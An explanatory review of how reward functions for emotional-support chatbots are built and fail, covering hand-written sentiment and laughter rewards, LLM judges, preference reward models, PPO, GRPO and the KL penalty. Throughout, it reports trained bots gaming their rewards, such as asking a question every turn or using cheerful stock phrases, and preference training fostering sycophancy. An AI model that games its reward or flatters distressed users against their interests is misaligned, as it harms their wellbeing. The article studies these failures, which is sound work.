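# How Reward Functions for Emotional-Support Chatbots Fail: Hand-Written Rules, Language-Model Judges and Human Feedback

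## How a reward trains a supportive dialogue agent

Emotional-support chatbots talk with people who are distressed, lonely or facing a hard decision, and try to help them cope. Most now run on large language models, and developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, produces replies. A scoring procedure, called the *reward function*, turns each reply or each conversation into a number, and training adjusts the policy to raise that number. No program can check a reply to someone whose marriage is ending the way it can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, so designers have to score something else that they hope goes along with good support, and their choice heavily affects what the chatbot learns.

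Much of the research starts from the definition of the task in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). A help-seeker has a negative emotion, with an intensity from 1 to 5, and a problem that caused it. The supporter knows none of this in advance. The supporter explores the problem, comforts the person and then helps them take action, in roughly that order, using eight strategies such as asking questions, reflecting feelings and offering suggestions. The conversation counts as effective if the intensity has fallen by the end. Liu and colleagues trained crowdworkers as supporters (425 of 5,449 applicants passed the tutorial) and had help-seekers rate their own emotion before and after each chat. The resulting dataset, ESConv, became a common resource for training and testing, and a review of the field, *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), has a section on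 publications that use it.

That design measures success only up to the end of the chat. It also leaves out two parts of the counselling theory behind it: a stage called insight, where the helper offers a new reading of the person's behaviour, and a skill called challenging, where the helper points out irrational beliefs. Liu and colleagues judged both too difficult for people without professional experience and replaced insight with comforting. That was sensible for crowdworkers, but their conversations probably give a model few good examples of a supporter disagreeing with the person they are helping.

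The simplest way to use such a dataset is to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the replies that human supporters wrote. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mainly copies observed replies and gives little control over strategy across a long conversation, where the value of a reply may show only several turns later. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models beat untuned ones at emotional support but risked empty, repetitive replies. Another reason to use rewards, which applies to language models generally, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one (Lambert, *Preference Data*). A developer can therefore get scores where ideal replies would be hard to obtain.

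### The loop

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a policy that has already been fine-tuned by imitation. The policy receives a conversation so far and writes one or more replies, sampling the words from its own probabilities. The reward function scores each reply. Training then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

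In this loop, the policy receives a score for each reply, but no example of a good reply and no explanation of the score. If warm replies score well and also happen to be long, training makes the policy's replies both warmer and longer, because the update doesn't separate warmth from length.

### Where the number comes from

A *hand-engineered reward* comes from rules or small classifiers that the designers chose. For example, they might run a sentiment classifier on the user's next message and give a higher reward when the message is more cheerful. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* describes an earlier system that added a sentiment score to BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference text. It also gives an example of how this type of reward would fail. A person with post-traumatic stress disorder who is having flashbacks needs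 neutral, grounding language, but the reward would favour an effusively empathetic reply.

Language models can supply the reward in two ways. An *LLM judge* is a language model that designers prompt to score or compare replies, often against a written list of criteria. A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the person seeking support, and some simulators also report how that person feels. In *RLVER* (2025), the reward for a whole dialogue of up to ten turns is the simulated user's final emotion score, scaled to between 0 and 1. Language models are attractive here because they respond to meaning, which word-counting rules cannot do, but somebody still has to write the prompt. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, note that a list of criteria rewards only what its writers thought to include.

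A *reward model* is a model that developers fit to human ratings or preferences and then use as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, gives the standard recipe. Labelers first wrote example replies for the policy to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally they trained the policy to raise the reward model's score. The link between rankings and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

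$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected replies, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Fitting the model means choosing $r$ to make the preferences people gave as probable as possible. The difference between two replies' scores is the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. With equal scores, either reply is equally likely to be preferred, while the higher-scoring reply has about a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1 and about 88% if they differ by 2. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences matter.

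The formula is the same regardless of who supplies the preferences and what they had in mind. The labelers for InstructGPT were contractors who had not written most of the prompts they judged, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Someone rating replies to a stranger's account of a family quarrel may have less information to judge by than someone rating a summary.

Researchers also mix these sources. *EmoLLM* (2026), a paper on emotional reasoning in language models, compares its method with several others, including one that uses rewards from simulated future turns, one that uses rewards from a simulated user's emotional state, and one that uses preference feedback on empathy and helpfulness.

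### One score per reply, or one per conversation

In the InstructGPT setup the policy answered a single prompt, got its reward, and the episode ended. Support takes many turns, so designers have to decide when to score. With a reward $r_i$ at each turn, training can credit the reply at turn $t$ with everything that follows it, as Zhang and colleagues do:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

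$T$ is the last turn, and the discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later turns count. If $\gamma$ is small, the policy learns to please the user immediately. Some systems, such as *RLVER*, instead give a single score to the finished conversation, which reflects how well it ended but not which turn helped. Working out which turn helped is called *credit assignment*, and several emotional-support systems differ mainly in how they do it.

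According to Lambert, human annotators normally give a preference only on the last reply of a conversation. *Multi-turn human feedback* is a different kind of data, in which people judge conversations of several turns.

### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Most work in this literature updates the agent with one of two algorithms. Both use an *advantage*, which is how much better a reply scored than some baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict future reward. PPO also limits the incentive for large updates. With the usual setting of 0.2, the objective offers no gain from pushing an action's probability more than 20% above or below its old value in one round of updates. On simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy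 gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. The policy writes a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt, and the group's own average is the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

*DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which Baldo and colleagues do not. GRPO saves memory by doing without the extra network, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it often needs far more samples per prompt. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), for example, uses groups of 16 after a first stage of imitation. Each reply is graded relative to the others in its group, so if all 16 flatter the user,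 the highest-scoring one still gets a positive advantage.

Most setups add a brake. The *KL penalty* (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) lowers the reward as the policy's wording drifts from that of a reference model, usually the one it started from:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

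$\pi$ is the policy's probability of writing reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When language models are trained with PPO, the penalty is usually part of the reward, as here, while GRPO puts it directly in the training objective. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the idea to Jaques and colleagues in 2019 and explains that without the penalty, the policy may exploit flaws in the reward model and end up writing nonsense. The penalty is good at preventing nonsense because the starting model almost never wrote any. It is less effective against habits the starting model already had, which probably include warm agreement.

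### Misspecification and hacking

Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward function that exists before any training, though people often use the term interchangeably with "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective. Even a perfectly accurate mood meter is a misspecified reward if the aim was to help people run their lives. Reward hacking happens during training, when the reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. If a policy finds a phrase that draws cheerful words from users who feel no better, it has hacked the mood meter.

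Whether a failure counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. By their definition, a policy that cheers people up but leaves them worse off a month later has hacked the reward if the true objective is how they are doing after a month. It seems clearer to call that case misspecification, since the classifier correctly measured mood but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. The remedies also differ, because a better classifier helps when a phrase fools the current one but doesn't fix a reward that ignores how people are doing a month later.

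Skalse and colleagues also proved that unhackable stand-ins are very rare. Across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. A good correlation with the true objective also gives little protection. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports hacking in simulated environments where the stand-in and the true reward had a significant positive correlation; only one of the four environments had a negative correlation.

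Researchers usually test for reward hacking by tracking the training reward and, at intervals, a measure that isn't used in training. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure falls, they conclude that the policy is exploiting the reward. Baldo and colleagues use an external benchmark as the second measure. The test will miss hacking if both measures have the same fault. For example, if the reward and the benchmark both score how supportive a reply sounds, they will rise together.

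The rewards used to train supportive agents usually don't measure what matters most, the user's wellbeing. *Wellbeing* is how a person fares over days or longer, and it can differ from both their mood during the conversation and their approval of the reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to regret, progress towards goals and the state of relationships as outcomes that single-session preferences often fail to capture. They also warn of *sycophancy*, agreement or endorsement that the facts or the user's interests do not justify, which preference training encourages when raters like being agreed with. They explain that developers train on more plentiful signals because outcomes weeks later require follow-up and arrive too late and too rarely to guide millions of small updates.

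### An invented example: the sister

This case and its numbers are invented. Dana has stopped speaking to her sister after an argument about who should look after their father. Late at night she tells a chatbot that she has blocked her sister's number and is done with her. The policy writes three replies. The agreeing reply tells her she had every right to do it and deserves some peace. The questioning reply says this sounds painful and asks what happened before she blocked the number. The disagreeing reply acknowledges the hurt, says one argument may not prove that her sister doesn't care, and asks whether Dana wants to leave open a way to reconcile.

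Each reply gets four scores from 0 to 1, which come from a sentiment rule applied to Dana's next message, an LLM judge with a prompt about empathy, Dana's own rating of the reply, and a questionnaire a month later about how she is doing. The numbers in brackets are GRPO advantages, calculated without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reply | Sentiment rule | LLM judge | Dana's approval | A month later |
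|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.9 (+0.4) | 0.7 (0.0) | 1.0 (+0.4) | 0.2 (−0.3) |
| Asks a question | 0.4 (−0.1) | 0.9 (+0.2) | 0.6 (0.0) | 0.6 (+0.1) |
| Disagrees gently | 0.2 (−0.3) | 0.5 (−0.2) | 0.2 (−0.4) | 0.7 (+0.2) |
| Group mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The sentiment rule and Dana's approval both reinforce the reply that agrees with her. The LLM judge reinforces the reply that asks a question, which is a decent result here. Only the questionnaire reinforces gentle disagreement, and the three scores available on the night of the conversation all make that reply less likely. This can happen even when the scores are accurate. The sentiment rule measured Dana's mood correctly, and she did like being told she was right.

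This does not mean that the agent should disagree more. If the sister had been stealing from their father for years, the month-later scores might be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with advantages of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. Rewarding approval would then have moved the agent in the right direction. But the approval scores could be identical in both versions of the story.

A KL penalty changes little. Suppose training on Dana's approval has made the agreeing reply ten times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the penalty is part of the reward and $\beta$ is 0.01, it deducts 0.01 × log 10, or about 0.02, which is small compared with an advantage of 0.4.

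Scoring more of the conversation helps somewhat. Suppose the disagreeing reply first lowers Dana's mood by 0.2, then the next two turns raise it by 0.1 and 0.6 as she talks through the quarrel. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the return for that first reply is −0.2 + 0.09 + 0.486, or about 0.38. If the agreeing reply brings +0.4, then 0, then −0.1, its return is about 0.32, so the disagreeing reply now ranks higher. But the return still leaves out everything after the last message of the night, and the questionnaire score may depend on whether Dana rings her sister the following week.

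## Hand-written rewards for sentiment, laughter and positive emotion

In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put dozens of chatbots on a public website for casual conversation on any topic, not emotional support. The bots were small neural networks trained on film dialogue and Reddit threads. The researchers wanted to use people's reactions to improve them. Users could vote each reply up or down, but few did, so the team looked for signs of enjoyment in what people typed. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) turned seven such signs into rewards in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) added others in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, including the last two in this table.

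| Reward | Psychological or practical reason | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Emotion helps create a sense of understanding | DeepMoji, a classifier that learned from tweets, predicts which of 64 emojis suit the user's message, and hand-set weights turn the prediction into a score |
| Sentiment transition | Mood should improve during a conversation | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one |
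| Conversation length | Long chats are a sign of engagement | $\gamma^{N-n}N$ for reply $n$ in a chat of $N$ turns |
| Words typed | Long messages are a sign of engagement | Number of words in the user's response |
| Laughter | Laughter builds solidarity | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's response (in 2020, also strings such as "lol") |
| Semantic similarity | Paraphrasing and matching someone's style help a conversation along | Closeness of the user's message and the bot's reply, after a second model has turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning |
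| Questions | Asking questions is part of active listening | 0.5 for a question word, plus 0.5 for a question mark |
| Low repetition (2020) | Earlier work had found that less repetition improves conversation | Minus the number of repeated words, within a reply or across the conversation, leaving out very common words |
| Bot sentiment (2020) | As for user sentiment | DeepMoji applied to the bot's own reply |

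The 2019 bots trained on a weighted sum of the first seven rewards, with weights from 0.12 for conversation length to 0.16 for questions. The length formula gives nearly all the credit to the last few replies. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, as it is elsewhere in the training, the second-to-last reply in a ten-turn chat gets 5 and the first gets about 0.02.

For the 2020 study, the team computed about 30 candidate rewards on stored chats and checked which were higher for replies that users had upvoted. User sentiment, laughter, low repetition and the bot's own sentiment passed this check. Conversation length failed, so the team dropped it, though it later became a commercial target.

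### Learning from stored chats

Jaques and colleagues trained their bots *offline*, on a fixed set of past conversations. The 2019 set held 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, and the 2020 set held about 45,000. A bot that keeps learning from strangers on the internet may pick up abuse from them, whereas developers can test an offline bot before anyone talks to it. Offline training also let the team devise a reward after the chats ended, compute it on the stored messages and train a new bot on it.

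The algorithm was a form of Q-learning. At each point in a reply, a network estimates how much future reward would follow each of 20,000 possible next words, and the bot favours words with high estimates. The estimates are noisy for words that rarely appear in that position in the stored chats, so the word with the highest estimate tends to be one that the network has overestimated. A bot that was still chatting would correct the estimate after using the word and getting a poor reaction, but offline training provides no new reactions, so the error remains and spreads into the estimates for earlier words.

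The researchers' main remedy was an early form of the KL penalty, applied to each word with $\beta$ set to 2. At that setting, a bot trained only to ask questions loses 2 × log 10, or about 4.6, when it makes a word ten times as likely as the original language model does, while a perfect question earns only 1. The team also ran the value network five times with random parts switched off and kept the lowest estimate, which made the bot less likely to choose words with little data behind them.

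Without the KL term, the bot exploited the rewards by asking a question every turn and always filling the limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). It produced lines such as "where did you say to me?". In the 2020 study, raters gave this kind of bot 1.15 out of 7 for diversity.

With the KL term, the bots wrote plausible sentences, but every bot trained on the combined rewards became more polite, cheerful and supportive. One of them answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was happy that the user was not alone. No rule rewarded these phrases directly. The researchers guess that people in the stored chats had responded well to them, which seems right. They measured the change by counting phrases from lists they had written. The list of supportive phrases includes "you're right", "you'll be fine" and "it will get better", and each use raises the count whether or not the person is right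 or will be fine. That hardly matters for people passing the time on a website, but in the invented example of Dana and her sister, "you're right" could have been the harmful reply.

Each of these rewards has a cheap solution that does nothing for the user. Only some of them turned up in the experiments.

| Reward | Cheapest way to earn it | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Pay compliments and collect the thanks | Partly. The bots became more cheerful and users wrote more positive messages, but nobody checked whether they felt better |
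| Sentiment transition | Upset the user early, then be pleasant | Only a possibility |
| Conversation length | Keep the problem from ever being settled | Only a possibility |
| Words typed | Be confusing, so that the user has to explain | Only a possibility. The bot trained on this reward did not even draw the longest messages |
| Laughter | Say something absurd and get a baffled "haha" | Only a possibility. The bot trained on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful one |
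| Semantic similarity | Repeat the user's message back | Only a possibility here, but a 2025 system did something close to it |
| Questions | Put a question word and a question mark in every reply | Yes, without the KL penalty |
| Low repetition | Write very short replies | Only a possibility |
| Bot sentiment | Use cheerful words whatever the user has said | Probably. The bot's sentiment rose, while its ratings were the lowest of the eight single-reward bots in 2020 |

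If the count was as simple as the 2019 description suggests, the laughter rule would also have counted ordinary words as laughter, because the string "ha" occurs in "that", "what" and "have". For example, it would have counted three laughs in "what does that have to do with anything".

### One reward per bot

Using the stored chats, the team could train several bots that differed only in their reward. In 2019, 90 crowdworkers gave 718 sets of ratings after chats of at least three turns. In 2020, 80 crowdworkers gave 600 sets after chats of at least six turns. They scored each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total runs from 5 to 35. The team trained all the single-reward bots with the KL penalty. The last column combines signs of a positive reaction in the users' messages, relative to the average of the eight single-reward bots of 2020.

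| Reward | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 | Users' reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original language model) | 18.59 | 16.03 | |
| Low repetition | | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Word overlap with the user | | 14.60 | −0.18 |
| Manual votes | 13.00 | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| User sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| Laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 | 0.01 |
| Questions | 14.71 | 14.05 | 0.09 |
| Semantic similarity | 12.43 | 12.85 | −0.11 |
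| Bot sentiment | | 12.05 | 0.14 |
| Words typed | 13.70 | | |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 | | |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | | |

The two years used different base models, so the comparisons that matter run down a column. (The 2019 paper reports no gain in quality over the original language model but doesn't give its score, which comes from the 2020 appendix.)

Jaques and colleagues conclude that signals such as sentiment train better bots than manual votes do, because votes are too sparse to learn from. The 2019 ratings support this, with 13.00 for the bot trained on votes and 15.40 for the one trained on user sentiment, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly. The 2020 ratings support it less well. The bot trained for low repetition scored about one point higher than the one trained on votes, but the one trained on user sentiment scored marginally lower, and each average has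 an interval of about two points either side. Training on votes did fail to achieve its own goal, since the resulting bot got slightly fewer upvotes than the average for the eight bots.

None of the rewards produced a bot that people rated above the original language model. The clearest failure was the reward for bot sentiment, which had passed the upvote check because the replies people liked tended to be more cheerful. The bot trained on it drew the most positive reactions of the eight but received the lowest ratings, about four points below the language model, with intervals that do not overlap. As in the simulated environments mentioned earlier, a positive correlation before training did little to prevent failure.

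The bots trained on all the rewards together show the same pattern. In 2020, the version whose algorithm was most like that of the single-reward bots scored higher than the language model on users' reactions (0.25 against −0.04) but lower on ratings (11.30 against 16.03). This fits the definition of reward hacking fairly well, and it happened despite a strong KL penalty. The choice of reward may not explain the whole gap in ratings. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led their bots to settle on a narrow range of conversations that had scored well, which would explain why they all repeated themselves more than the language model did. But the low-repetition and bot-sentiment bots learned from the same data with the same algorithm and ended up 3.4 points apart, so the reward clearly mattered.

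These ratings also come from people paid to chat casually with a bot. They can show that users enjoyed a conversation less, but they don't measure how anyone felt the next day.

### SUPPORTER: positive emotion as the goal

By 2023 researchers were using similar rewards for emotional support. In *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined support as moving the user towards positive emotion and used the ESConv conversations to build a system, SUPPORTER, to do this.

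The reinforcement learning in SUPPORTER trains a policy to choose among small modules, called experts, rather than to choose words directly. The experts predict the user's current and next emotions and the keywords that would keep a reply on topic. The policy picks an expert, adds that expert's output to its input conversation, and repeats this a set number of times, normally twice. A decoder then writes the reply. Throughout training, the decoder keeps learning to imitate the human replies in ESConv, which probably limits how much the rewards can change its replies.

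The conversation-level emotion reward compares the reply with everything the user has written so far:

$$r_{\text{conv}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{M}\right)\big(f(y) - f(c_t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the amount of positive emotion a classifier finds in a text, $y$ is the reply, and $c_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$. $T$ is the current turn, and $M$ is the maximum number of turns, set to 10. Zhou and colleagues wanted the agent to begin with empathy and become more encouraging as the conversation went on, and the sum does grow with each turn. If every user message scores 0.1 and the reply scores 0.9, the reward rises from about 0.8 at the first turn to about 4.7 at the tenth.

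The problem is that $f(y)$ measures the emotion in the agent's own words. The user's messages only set the level that the reply must exceed, so the sadder the user has been, the higher a cheerful reply scores. The classifier is also only 66% accurate. A happy stock phrase is the easiest way to score well, as the study's results for MoEL show. MoEL, an older empathetic chatbot that never trained on this reward, often fell back on "I am glad I could help you". It had the highest conversation-level emotion score among the models compared with SUPPORTER, 0.658, and one of the lowest scores for coherence. In a sample conversation, a user has just lost a job after ten years, and MoEL replies that it is great they have a great job. SUPPORTER's own samples include "I am glad that I could be of some help to you", but that reply was reasonable because it came late in the conversation, when the user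 had said they were confident of finding a better job.

The turn-level emotion reward uses the user's next message, $c_{\text{next}}$:

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{M}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\big|f(y) - f(c_{\text{next}})\big|\right)$$

The reward is highest when the reply and the next message are equally positive. Zhou and colleagues describe it as capturing the user's feedback. But the next message comes from ESConv, where the help-seeker was answering a human supporter, so nothing SUPPORTER writes can change it. The easiest strategy is to guess the tone of the next message and match it. A gloomy reply before a gloomy message would score well, though the study doesn't report this happening. The reward is also supposed to encourage a closer match towards the end of the conversation, but its first factor falls from 0.99 at turn 1 to 0 at turn 10, so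 a mismatch lowers the reward least at the end.

Two coherence rewards are meant to stop the agent from cheering people up regardless of what they said. For contextual coherence, a classifier estimates whether the reply belongs to the conversation so far. It was trained to tell real pairs of context and reply from random ones, and does so with 85% accuracy. The reward multiplies this estimate by $e^{q-1}$, where $q$ is the share of the reply's keywords that a graph of ESConv vocabulary links to keywords in the conversation. The factor is 1 if all of them are linked and about 0.37 if none are. Future coherence applies the same method to the user's next message, using a classifier with 77% accuracy. An agent could in principle earn both rewards by stringing together words that usually occur near the user's topic. The classifiers' training makes this more likely, because telling a real reply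 from a random sentence depends mostly on topic.

The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, give these scores. The diversity column is the percentage of distinct words in the replies.

| Version | Conversation emotion | Turn emotion | Contextual coherence | Future coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system (two expert choices) | 0.743 | 0.409 | 0.681 | 0.472 | 4.93 |
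| No emotion rewards | 0.664 | 0.391 | 0.660 | 0.457 | 4.69 |
| No coherence rewards | 0.707 | 0.401 | 0.652 | 0.448 | 4.80 |
| Experts chosen at random | 0.683 | 0.395 | 0.657 | 0.454 | 4.75 |
| Initial imitation stage only | 0.629 | 0.402 | 0.644 | 0.444 | 4.67 |
| No initial imitation stage | 0.673 | 0.403 | 0.638 | 0.453 | 4.55 |
| One expert choice | 0.801 | 0.382 | 0.668 | 0.466 | 4.40 |
| Four expert choices | 0.673 | 0.413 | 0.594 | 0.431 | 5.05 |

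The version without the initial imitation stage scored lower than the full system on all four rewards. With the weights used in training (1.0 for turn emotion and future coherence, 0.1 for the other two), its scores total 0.99, compared with 1.02 for the full system. Zhou and colleagues say that this version greedily maximised the rewards and that dialogue quality suffered, but the scores don't support the first claim.

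The version with a single expert choice is closer to the pattern they describe. It has the highest conversation-level emotion score of any version, but the lowest diversity and the weakest match to the user's next message. The evidence is still mixed, because its replies overlapped slightly more with the human replies than the full system's did. SUPPORTER's reward therefore has an obvious loophole, but the results don't clearly show that the policy exploited it.

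All four scores in the table are also the training rewards, so they can't show whether the support was good. In a separate check, three crowdworkers acted out 100 situations from the dataset with pairs of systems and said which they preferred. On supportiveness, they chose SUPPORTER over BlenderBot-Joint, a similar model trained by imitation, in 59% of comparisons and BlenderBot-Joint in 34%. They also preferred SUPPORTER to the version with random experts, by 51% to 34%, which is some evidence that training on the rewards helped. However, the instructions defined supportiveness as being more likely to turn negative emotions positive, so the workers were judging the same goal as the reward, and they were playing people with problems they didn't have.

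### More components

If one reward is easy to exploit, an obvious response is to use several, so that gaming one loses points on another. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* gives this as a reason for its five-part reward. The 2025 system is a version of GPT-2, a language model small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers, and its developers intend it to suggest replies to therapists. It learned from scenes in *In Treatment*, a television series about a therapist, first by imitation and then with PPO. The reward was

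$$r = 1.1\,r_{\text{quality}} + 1.2\,r_{\text{emotion}} + 1.1\,r_{\text{relevance}} + 0.7\,r_{\text{empathy}} + 0.7\,r_{\text{sentiment}}$$

The quality term penalises repetition and meaningless text. The relevance term measures how similar the reply is in meaning to the user's message, much like the semantic similarity reward of 2019. Two off-the-shelf classifiers score empathy and positive sentiment. After each reply, the model also writes one of seven labels for the therapist's emotion, and the emotion term rewards it when this label matches the one in the dataset.

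The main result is 99.34% accuracy on those emotion labels, up from 66.96% for the untrained model. (For the model trained only by imitation, the paper gives 92.29% in a table and 95.37% in the text.) The reward's emotion term trains the model to get these labels right, so this accuracy isn't independent of the reward. It is also weak evidence about the quality of the replies, because the model writes the label after the reply and can give a bad reply a suitable label. Most of the therapist's lines in the dataset are labelled neutral, so "neutral" is usually correct. The developers report that the model overfit to neutral emotion. They see some benefit in this because therapists often stay neutral on purpose, but it makes the 99% accuracy less impressive.

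The relevance term could reward the model for repeating what the user said. When a user said that an ex kept texting and they didn't know how to respond, the model sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" The developers considered this simplistic paraphrasing and blamed the weight on relevance, which they had not tuned systematically. Reflecting a person's words back is a real counselling technique, and this reply would occasionally be fine. The other four terms do little to prevent such echoes, since a short one is fluent, doesn't repeat itself and can carry a neutral label.

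Two parts of the evaluation are more independent of the reward. The first is word overlap with the reference replies, which the reward didn't use. Reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-L from 0.108 to 0.132 on the television dialogues. On ESConv, which the model had not trained on, ROUGE-L rose from 0.093 to 0.100, but BLEU and another overlap measure, METEOR, fell. The second is a set of ratings by the language model GPT-4o-mini, which scored 100 samples from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The reinforcement-learning version averaged 1.718 and the imitation version 1.655. Some criteria, such as relevance and emotional validation, resemble parts of the reward, so these ratings aren't fully independent of it. On practical helpfulness, which no part of the reward covers, the scores were 1.49 and 1.48. Together, these results show a small gain at best, and GPT-4o-mini rated both versions near the bottom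 of its scale.

### Repetitive replies and reweighting

The bots of 2020 repeated themselves more after reinforcement learning, and much larger models have the same problem. *COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; later renamed PEER) trained a model with about seven billion parameters to reason through the user's situation and emotions, choose a support strategy and then reply. The reward came from a model fitted to about 11,000 human labels rather than from hand-written rules. This reward model gave +1 or −1 for each of three reasoning steps and for whether the reply was at least as good as a reference, with another point for a complete format. The replies still grew more alike late in training. Wang and colleagues link this to *entropy collapse*, in which a policy concentrates its probability on a few high-scoring outputs.

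Their remedy is a hand-written correction that shrinks the reward of a repetitive reply:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{(1 + \tau s_i^{\text{in}})(1 + \tau s_i^{\text{hi}})}$$

The term $s_i^{\text{in}}$ is the reply's average similarity to the other replies in its GRPO group, and $s_i^{\text{hi}}$ is its average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation. The coefficient $\tau$ is close to 0 for very short replies, so that greetings avoid the penalty, and close to 1 for long ones. If two long replies both score 5 before the penalty, one with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 drops to about 1.7, while one with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 drops only to about 3.2, so training now favors the second reply.

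As printed, the formula has two weaknesses. Dividing a negative reward brings it closer to zero. Two bad replies that both earn −3, with the same similarities as before, end up at about −1.0 and −1.9, so the more repetitive one gets the higher reward. The correction also does nothing when all the replies in a group are equally repetitive, because it scales their rewards by the same factor, which GRPO removes when it divides by the group's standard deviation. So the correction may work best early on, while the policy still produces some variety, and worst after the collapse it is meant to prevent. The study doesn't test either case.

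Wang and colleagues let their models talk to a simulated help-seeker and scored the conversations with two language models. The expression score, which reflects the diversity of replies, was 76.04 after imitation alone, 64.87 after reinforcement learning, and 76.92 for the version with the correction. That version's empathy score also rose slightly, from 86.96 to 88.15. The correction may not have caused these improvements. Wang and colleagues mention only the reweighting when they define that version, but when they discuss the results they credit another technique, in which a language model rewrites training dialogues to suit different personalities. If the best version used both, the experiment can't separate their effects.

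## Language models asked whether the user feels better

Hand-written rules score surface features of a conversation, such as cheerful words or question marks. A more direct method is to give a language model the conversation and ask it whether the person feels better. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this method to provide the reward for a system called PPDPP, and several later systems adopted it.

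PPDPP trains its policy, a planner that picks one of the eight ESConv strategies at each turn, but not the model that writes the replies. The planner is RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than ChatGPT. ChatGPT writes the supporter's reply, following a fixed instruction for the chosen strategy. For "Question", for example, the instruction is to ask the patient to elaborate on the situation. ChatGPT also simulates the user as a patient whose problem and emotion come from an ESConv case and who replies in one short sentence. It also serves as the LLM judge, or *critic*, which answers a multiple-choice question about the conversation so far. The planner first learns to imitate the strategies that human supporters chose, then trains by reinforcement learning on 1,000 simulated conversations.

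### How four answers become a reward

After each exchange, the critic answers the question "Has the Patient's issue been solved?" with one of four sentences:

| Critic's answer | Value |
|---|---|
| No, the Patient feels worse. | −1.0 |
| No, the Patient feels the same. | −0.5 |
| No, but the Patient feels better. | 0.5 |
| Yes, the Patient's issue has been solved. | 1.0 |

The answer can change from one sample to the next, so Deng and colleagues take ten samples and average their values:

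$$v_t = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} M(a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $M$ is the mapping in the table, and $l$ is the number of samples. If the average reaches 0.5, the conversation ends as a success and the planner receives the average as its reward. Otherwise the reward is −0.1 and the conversation continues. A conversation that has not succeeded after eight turns ends as a failure, and the planner receives the last average as its reward.

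In the paper's example, three of the five samples for one turn are "better" and two are "solved". The average is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.0) / 5 = 0.7, so the conversation ends and the planner receives a reward of 0.7.

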